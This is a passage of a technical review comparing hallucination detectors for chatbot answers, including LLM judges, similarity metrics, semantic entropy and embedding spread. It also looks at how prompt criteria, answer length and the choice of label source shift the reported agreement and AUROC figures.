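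The low figures for GPT-5.4 don't necessarily mean that it judged badly. The annotator labeled the answers for factual correctness, but the prompt asked about faithfulness, and by that standard answer C about the Eiffel Tower is a hallucination. GPT-5.4 may have applied the prompt more literally than Claude did. Testing this would require labeling the same answers for faithfulness, which Valjakka and colleagues leave to future work.

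The two prompts also differed in form, since the second included a decision tree. The researchers therefore wrote a short factual-correctness prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree, then ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

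The criterion mattered much more than the decision tree, which had a small effect and lowered agreement when added to the faithfulness criterion. The factual-correctness prompt needed only a few lines, including one stating that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

G-Eval users write their own criteria. A criterion that forbids anything outside the reference would probably lower the grades of correct but detailed answers, as the faithfulness prompt did here.

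It is uncertain how far the figures apply to G-Eval, because the judges gave yes-or-no labels and G-Eval gives graded scores. With graded scores, an evaluator could adjust the threshold to offset a judge that is too strict, but this would help only if the judge still scored answers with true additions higher than those with false ones.

### The direction of the errors

Two scores with similar kappas can make opposite mistakes. The totals below combine the study's error counts for the three models. The similarity scores use the thresholds tuned on the test answers.

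| Source of labels | Non-hallucinated answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers let through (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| Llama 3 8B, factual-correctness prompt | 26 (5%) | 260 (65%) |
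| BERTScore | 128 (26%) | 127 (32%) |
| BARTScore, answer given reference | 155 (31%) | 139 (35%) |
| BARTScore, reference given answer | 90 (18%) | 164 (41%) |
| ROUGE-L | 48 (10%) | 197 (49%) |
| Entailment model | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |

GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 acceptable answers. Using those labels would give Mistral a hallucination rate of 99% instead of 51%.

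The entailment model was even stricter. It tested whether the reference implied the whole answer, using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Nearly every answer failed, because a reference that is just a name or date can hardly imply a full sentence with extra details. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised the average kappa from about 0.04 to 0.33, still well below the better judges' scores.

The two directions of BARTScore differ roughly as their formulas suggest. The version that scores the answer penalises true details that the reference lacks, and it flagged acceptable answers more often than the version that scores the reference, which missed more hallucinations. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, which the researchers chose to maximise kappa rather than to balance the two kinds of error.

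With a similarity score, an evaluator can move the threshold to flag fewer acceptable answers or miss fewer hallucinations. A yes-or-no judge has no threshold, so the evaluator has to change the prompt or replace the judge, and a new prompt can overcorrect. With the factual-correctness prompt instead of the faithfulness prompt, Llama 3 8B flagged 26 acceptable answers rather than 216, but missed 260 hallucinations rather than 108.

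Before the main test, all seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false addition. Llama 3 8B still missed about two thirds of the real hallucinations in the main test. The check showed that a judge could apply the rules to obvious cases, but not that it could reliably find errors in real answers.

### True additions and long answers

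To test whether true additions caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as not hallucinated. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each answer to its core by deleting words, without adding, changing or reordering any. People checked the shortened versions and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

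GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Forty-five verdicts changed from hallucinated to not hallucinated, and four changed the other way.

One of the original answers correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The judge flagged this answer but accepted the version without the addition. Other deleted passages, including remarks about being an AI model and general advice on where to learn more, were not really claims about the subject.

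The experiment gives good evidence that additions cause many of the false alarms, because the core of each answer stayed the same. Additions don't explain every false alarm, since 28 answers drew one in both versions. The researchers did not repeat the test with BERTScore or BARTScore. Deleting additions would probably raise both scores when the reference is short, but it would also remove any false details in the additions, which an evaluator wants to find.

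Agreement also fell as answers got longer. The three judges with the highest overall agreement (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, all with the factual-correctness prompt) disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

Another 258 answers had reached the length limit and stopped in mid-text. The limit was 96 tokens for Llama and 128 for the other two models. The kappas for complete and cut-off answers were:

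| Source of labels | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.24 |

On complete answers, the best judges agreed with the first annotator almost as well as the second annotator did, but on cut-off answers they agreed much less well than the second annotator. Longer answers contain more claims, and one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, so there are more chances to disagree.

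Length is probably not the only cause. About three quarters of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, which was harder to label in general. The two annotators' kappa was 0.69 there, compared with 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on HotpotQA. Still, the longest answers in this study were only about a paragraph long. Current chatbots often write several, and the results give little reason to expect a single verdict on the whole text to stay as reliable at that length.

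### Agreement among the judges

The judges accessed through OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the annotator. Among the four with factual-correctness prompts, pairwise kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 and averaged 0.78. Their kappa with the annotator averaged about 0.71. The comparison included GPT-5-mini with more than one prompt, which may have raised the agreement between judges a little.

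Some of the gap may come from the annotator's mistakes, since the main results use one person's labels and nobody else checked the disputed cases. But the judges may also share errors, for example because they learned the same misconception or misjudge the same kind of sentence. A majority vote can remove an error that only one judge makes, but not one that most of them share.

The smaller judges that the researchers ran themselves agreed less with this group, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.66. BERTScore, ROUGE-L and the entailment model agreed only weakly with the other sources of labels.

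Two of the small judges also graded their own answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 51% of those in Gemma's and 76% of those in Mistral's. Gemma 2 9B missed 33% of its own, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Each judge's miss rate on its own answers fell between its rates on the other two models' answers, so these figures show no clear self-preference. Self-preference is still possible, because some models' hallucinations may have been harder to spot than others'.

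All the answers came from small, older models, and every question was in English with a short reference answer. Mistakes by today's strongest chatbots may be subtler and harder for a judge to catch. But stronger judges than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since appeared, so the study may understate how well judges perform now. The finding most likely to last is that the criterion in the prompt can matter more than the choice between two strong judges.

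### Two company chatbots

Companies that run chatbots often lack a large set of labelled answers. Fani had one human-resources expert at the software company SAP grade 100 answers from each of three versions of an internal chatbot. One version was based on LongT5, a smaller model fine-tuned on the company's questions, and the other two on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The expert graded readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability from 1 to 5, and G-Eval used the same criteria and scale.

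The table compares the average truthfulness grades with the average BERTScore. The last two columns give each score's Spearman correlation with the expert's grades:

| Chatbot | Expert's grade | G-Eval's grade | BERTScore | G-Eval, correlation | BERTScore, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5 | 3.67 | 3.36 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 4.41 | 4.80 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

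G-Eval ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the expert, while BERTScore gave them nearly the same scores. Both metrics became less useful for ranking individual answers as the chatbots improved. One likely reason is that most of GPT-4's answers were good, so they differed little in quality. Fani suggests that the similarity scores also became less useful because the GPT models wrote longer and more varied sentences than LongT5.

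G-Eval's advantage was clearest for truthfulness, while its correlations for readability were only 0.14 to 0.40. The comparison with BERTScore is also less exact than it appears in the table, because Fani does not specify which of the expert's four grades the BERTScore correlations use. The definition of truthfulness covered missing details as well as false ones, so a low truthfulness grade did not always mean a hallucination.

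G-Eval scored GPT-4's answers higher on average than the expert did, and LongT5's answers lower. That would fit a preference for text from a related model, since G-Eval normally used GPT-4 as the judge at the time. The study had only one expert and no second judge, so it can't separate such a bias from ordinary differences in strictness. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (2024) appears to describe the same expert evaluation, so it does not add independent evidence.

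The Dutch software company AFAS wanted to check its support chatbot's answers without the cost and inconsistency of a judge model. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) describes a score built from simple rules, such as whether every button or menu item in an answer also appears in the help documents. The score's rank correlation with the support staff's truthfulness ratings was 0.28 in Dutch and 0.37 when the researchers translated the text into English. The score is far from reliable, but these correlations are in the same range as BERTScore's results at SAP.

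## Semantic entropy against judges and cosine similarity on the same answers

The judges that agreed well with human labels had a reference answer to check against. Live chatbots usually have no reference answer, so the relevant comparison is between judges working without one and scores computed from repeated answers. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the two approaches using uqlm, a Python toolkit they developed at the health company CVS Health. They tested semantic entropy, cosine similarity, BERTScore and judge models on the same answers, but did not test BARTScore.

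### Six benchmarks without a reference for the judge

The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC contain multiple-choice questions, and PopQA and NQ-Open contain questions that the model answers briefly in its own words. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each answered every question once and then 15 more times. The researchers tested how well each score predicted whether the first answer was correct.

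To make the scores comparable, the researchers converted each one to a confidence from 0 to 1. For semantic entropy, which counts all 16 answers, the formula is:

confidence = 1 − semantic entropy / ln 16

If 12 of the 16 answers to the Eiffel Tower question give 1889 and four give 1887, the entropy is 0.56. Dividing this by ln 16 (2.77) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.80, whichever year the first answer gave. The toolkit's other sampling-based scores compare the first answer with the 15 extra ones, so they can change with the first answer's year. The simplest of them, the share of extra answers that match the first exactly, would be 11/15 = 0.73 if the first answer were "1889" and 3/15 = 0.20 if it were "1887".

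Semantic entropy did well despite this handicap, probably because a model's first answer usually belongs to the largest group. On SVAMP, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemini's answers, compared with 0.51 for the better of the two judges, which is about the same as guessing.

The table shows F1 for Gemini's answers, which here measures how well a score identifies correct answers, not hallucinated ones. The second column gives the F1 of the best sampling-based score, which was semantic entropy on four datasets. On the other two, it was a score that uses an entailment model to measure how rarely the extra answers contradict the first.

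| Dataset | Best sampling-based score | Best judge | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.89 (semantic entropy) | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 (non-contradiction) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 (semantic entropy) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| CSQA | 0.81 (non-contradiction) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 (semantic entropy) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.53 (semantic entropy) | 0.42 | 0.49 |

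These values depend heavily on how often the model was right. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, well above the judge's 0.60. The judge's approval was almost no help in identifying correct answers, since 71% of the SVAMP answers it accepted were correct.

Cosine similarity was less consistent. By F1, it was among the best scores on AI2-ARC but near the bottom on PopQA. The format of the answers may explain this. AI2-ARC questions are multiple choice, so a model that chooses the same option each time produces nearly identical texts. On PopQA, a model that is guessing may name a different person each time, and the embeddings of two short names can be fairly close even though the answers conflict. An entailment model is more likely to treat them as different answers.

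Confidence scores can also be used to filter answers. On NQ-Open, Gemini was right 28% of the time overall, but 63% of the time when the best sampling-based score gave a confidence above 0.6. Filtering by a judge's verdict barely improved accuracy on four of the six datasets, including NQ-Open. The results for GPT-3.5's answers were similar.

### Why the judges lost

The judges in this experiment received only the question and the proposed answer, so they had to come up with the correct answer themselves. One of the two judges was the model that had written the proposed answer, so it probably made many of the same mistakes when judging.

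The prompt made arithmetic especially hard because it allowed the judge to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", without working through the problem first. Semantic entropy used the chatbot's 15 extra answers, each a new attempt at the problem, so it also took far more computation than a judge that replied once.

The three permitted replies counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. A judge that calls most answers correct gives most of them the same score, and a tied pair adds only half a point to the AUROC calculation. G-Eval's probability weighting would break some of these ties, but it could not supply knowledge the judge lacks.

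Finally, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 were weak judges by current standards, and Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models or other prompts might do better. Their results are compatible with the Helsinki study, where Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 agreed well with the human annotator, because those models had a reference answer and far more knowledge. The uqlm experiments are weak evidence about judges in general, though they do give good reason not to ask an old model for a one-word verdict without a reference answer.

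### What the weighted combination added

The last column of the table comes from a weighted average of the individual confidence scores, including the judges' verdicts and two scores based on Gemini's token probabilities. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers used software to search for the best weights and threshold on four fifths of the graded answers, then tested them on the remaining fifth. They did this five times.

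The combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets. By F1, it clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K, tied on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. The search could always have put all the weight on the best single score. Where the combination did worse, either the weights suited the tuning answers better than the test answers or the search missed the best weights.

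Combining scores is still useful because the best single score changes from dataset to dataset, and a combination reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. For example, the lowest token probability in the answer did very well on NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K. However, tuning the weights requires graded answers from the same kind of task, and the main attraction of sampling-based scores is that they work without graded answers.

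### Very small models

*HalluScan* tested semantic entropy and a judge on much smaller chatbots. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three datasets (TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge), giving 600 answers. The judge split each answer into claims and reported the share that the context and general knowledge supported. Semantic entropy used five samples per question.

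Semantic entropy and the judge both performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.527 and 0.510 after the study reversed both scores. In their original direction, the AUROCs were 0.473 and 0.490, so both scores tended to rate correct answers as slightly more suspicious than hallucinated ones. An evaluator without labels can't check whether a score needs reversing.

The study attributes the reversal to small models repeating the same misconception when they are wrong and varying more when they are right. That would be an extreme case of the repeated errors that semantic entropy is known to miss, but the study's results by dataset do not fit this explanation well. On TruthfulQA, the dataset built around misconceptions, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction would have given 0.55. The reversal helped most on ARC-Challenge, where it raised the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70,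 but only five of the 200 answers in that set were hallucinations.

The pooled figures are also hard to interpret because the hallucination rate varied widely across the three datasets, from 93% on TruthfulQA and 74% on Natural Questions to 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. A score that only tracked which dataset a question came from could therefore do fairly well on the pooled answers.

Self-evaluation performed best, with an AUROC of 0.688. The study abbreviates it as "SE", which often stands for semantic entropy in other papers, and defines it as having the model explain and rate its confidence in each of its own claims from 1 to 10. That would make it a kind of self-judging, and its success would contrast with the failure of the one-word self-judge in the uqlm tests. However, a later passage attributes its performance to the similarity of embeddings, so it is unclear what the method measured.

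Reversed semantic entropy was the best calibrated of the six methods, meaning that its values came closest to the actual share of hallucinations. This is weak evidence that it can detect them. About 56% of the 600 answers were hallucinated, so a method that scored every answer 0.56 would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish hallucinated answers from the others.

### Long answers

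Semantic entropy has a different problem with long answers. Two 500-word texts almost never imply each other, so each sample forms its own group and the entropy is at or near its maximum for every question.

Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026) instead propose in *Embedding Trust* measuring how widely the sampled answers' embeddings spread out, which they call semantic isotropy. The method applies von Neumann entropy, the graded measure that Pawar and colleagues also tested, to the cosine similarities between the answers. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples gives a score from 0, when all the embeddings point the same way, to 1, when they are as spread out as possible.

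For three long answers, the score would be 0.26 if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.58 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7. Semantic entropy would probably be at its maximum in both cases.

To test the method, the researchers had three models write answers of about 500 words on 1,000 topics from TriviaQA and on 182 people. Two of the models also wrote answers on 509 books. Each model wrote 10 or 20 answers per topic. GPT-4.1 Mini split the answers into segments and checked each one against a Wikipedia text. A topic's factuality is the average share of true segments across its answers.

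For each score, the table gives R², the share of the variation in factuality between topics that a straight-line fit explains. LUQ-Atomic, an existing method for long texts, uses an entailment model to compare the samples statement by statement. The last column uses the Nomic v1 encoder.

| Topics | Chatbot | Semantic entropy | LUQ-Atomic | Embedding spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
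| TriviaQA | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| People | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| People | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| People | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Books | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Books | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Semantic entropy explained almost nothing except in Llama's answers about people. The test used the version that compares whole answers. It did not include the claim-by-claim version that Farquhar and colleagues designed for biographies, which might have done better.

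The spread of the embeddings was more informative in every row, but Nomic v1 is an encoder that favours this measure. For Llama's answers on the TriviaQA topics, R² ranged from 0.00 to 0.27 depending on the encoder, while perplexity, a simple measure based on token probabilities, reached 0.09. The paper's full results therefore do not match its claim that its method beats every alternative with every encoder. An evaluator would need some topics of known factuality to choose an encoder.

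The method took 1.8 seconds to score 20 answers, compared with about five minutes for LUQ-Atomic. Six to eight samples gave results close to those from ten. In separating topics above 50% factuality from those below, the method had an AUROC of about 0.95 for Phi's answers about books and 0.90 for Llama's answers about people.

But the method gives one score per prompt and can't locate the false claim. It also fails when a model's answers are wrong but similar to each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this partly explains the weak results for GPT-4.1 Mini on the TriviaQA topics, since its answers kept a uniform style even when they contained errors. Results for the same model were much better on people, so its greater ability is probably not the main cause.

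GPT-4.1 Mini labelled these answers, without human labellers. On a sample of topics, its labels agreed with the majority verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek 76–91% of the time. When the researchers replaced their own fact-checking procedure with an older one, FActScore, R² for Llama's answers about people rose from 0.45 to 0.74, even though the answers and embeddings were the same.

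### Testing detectors with borrowed labels

Most tests of semantic entropy rely on automatic labels, because checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive. They use one score to label answers as hallucinated or not, then measure how well another score predicts those labels. *The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the result can depend on the score used for labeling.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The study labelled every answer twice. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L, with answers below 0.3 counted as hallucinated. The other came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals also counted as hallucinations. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the models received no example answers:

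| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore measures how much a model's internal representations vary across repeated answers, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions those representations occupy. At least one of the two beat semantic entropy for each model with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy came first for both models when a judge labeled the same answers.

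The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, exaggerates the change. It refers to perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31%. That is still a large loss, since 0.584 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

ROUGE-L produces poor labels here because it penalises length. The usual version, an F1 score, averages precision and recall over the words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If the reference is one word and an n-word answer contains it, precision is 1/n, recall is 1, and the score is 2/(n + 1). For the reference "1889", the answer "It opened in 1889" scores 2/5 = 0.40 and passes the 0.3 threshold. "It opened in 1889, two years after building began" scores 2/10 = 0.20 and counts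 as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words fails.

The same effect appeared in the study's data, where answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were correct. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the detection AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new claims.

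The threshold probably caused more of the error than ROUGE's ranking of the answers. ROUGE, used as a continuous score, separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore reached only 0.77 and 0.73, so replacing ROUGE with an embedding score would not have solved the problem.

### The 200 answers that people checked

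To find out which labels to trust, three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers:

| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinations caught. ROUGE and the judge both caught nearly all the hallucinations, but 60% of the answers ROUGE flagged were not hallucinated, compared with 26% for the judge.

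The text of *The Illusion of Progress* is inconsistent on this point. One passage correctly describes ROUGE as having high recall and low precision, but the next paragraph says it has high precision and misses many errors. An earlier version of the paper makes the second claim in both places. The table is more believable than that claim, because a score that fails long answers should flag too many answers.

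The researchers also chose the 200 answers to include a balanced share of cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, rather than sampling at random. In each of those cases, one of the two had to be wrong. Suppose the two agree on 90% of all answers and are always right when they agree, and the judge is right in 80% of the disagreements. ROUGE would then be right on 92% of all answers and the judge on 98%. In a sample where half the cases were disagreements, those figures would fall to 60% and 90%. The check is therefore good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two disagree, but it doesn't show how often either is wrong on ordinary answers.

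### Length as a shared bias

Labelling errors can inflate a detector's AUROC if the errors and the detector's scores both depend on the same irrelevant feature. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of labelling error. Errors unrelated to the detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour one detector over another. For example, if half the answers are hallucinated and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have about 0.74. Errors that correlate with the detector's score distort the comparison between detectors, and more data won't remove the distortion.

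A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 answers consist of 25 short correct ones, 25 long correct ones, 25 short wrong ones and 25 long wrong ones. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags longer answers has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the label source marks every wrong answer and every long answer as hallucinated. Only the 25 short correct answers are still labelled correct. Of the 75 labelled hallucinations, 50 are longer than those answers and 25 tie with them. Ties count as half, so the detector's AUROC rises to (50 + 12.5) / 75 = 0.83.

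Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in tests with four models, four datasets and eight detection methods. They also had four people label 450 answers and compared the results with several automatic label sources. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa over the four annotators, and the rank correlation between each source's score and the answer's length in tokens:

| Source of labels | Kappa with the annotators | Correlation with length |
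|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a trained consistency model | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Judge model | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another annotator | 0.83–0.86 | – |

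The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Cosine similarity at a threshold of 0.9 was useless because it gave nearly every answer the same label. *HIDE and Seek* used the same threshold, which may work better with another encoder and dataset.

ROUGE-L recall did well because it ignores extra words in an answer. With the reference "1889", both Eiffel Tower answers in the ROUGE example would score 1. A chatbot could exploit this by listing several years, including the right one.

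Among the detectors, the probability of the whole answer correlated most strongly with length (0.9 in absolute value), because it falls with every added token. Semantic entropy had a weaker correlation of 0.3 or 0.1, depending on whether the calculation corrected each sample's probability for length. A classifier trained to predict ROUGE labels had a correlation of 0.7 with length, while one trained on judge labels had none. Labels from a length-biased metric such as ROUGE can therefore bias a detector trained on them, as well as the test used to evaluate it.

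The detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* fit this account. EigenScore and effective rank, which lost much of their apparent accuracy when scored against judge labels, correlated with length at 0.76 to 0.89. Semantic entropy's correlation with length was lower, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

### Whether length is a real signal

The two studies disagree about what length is worth once a judge supplies the labels. Santilli and colleagues found that the length of an answer then ranked last among the detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it remained useful. These AUROCs, again averaged over three datasets, come from a separate run in which the models first saw five example answers:

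| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, average length scored within 0.02 of semantic entropy without an entailment model. Because the labels came from a judge, this result is less likely to be the kind of artefact ROUGE produces, although a judge could also be harsher on long answers.

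A further experiment suggests that answer length is a partly real but fragile signal of error. When asked for concise answers, a model was right 69.7% of the time, and its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones. When asked for long answers, it was right 60.4% of the time, and its right and wrong answers had almost the same average length. Length seems to help detect errors only if the model is free to be brief when it knows the answer, so differences in prompts and datasets could explain why the two studies disagree.

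Judge labels can also share biases with the detectors they are used to evaluate. If the same model groups the sampled answers for semantic entropy and then labels which answers are correct, one error can affect both steps. A judge's labels may also depend on how confident the wording is, which would favour detectors that ask a chatbot how sure it is. Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the judge rarely errs, as in their short factual questions, and recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset.
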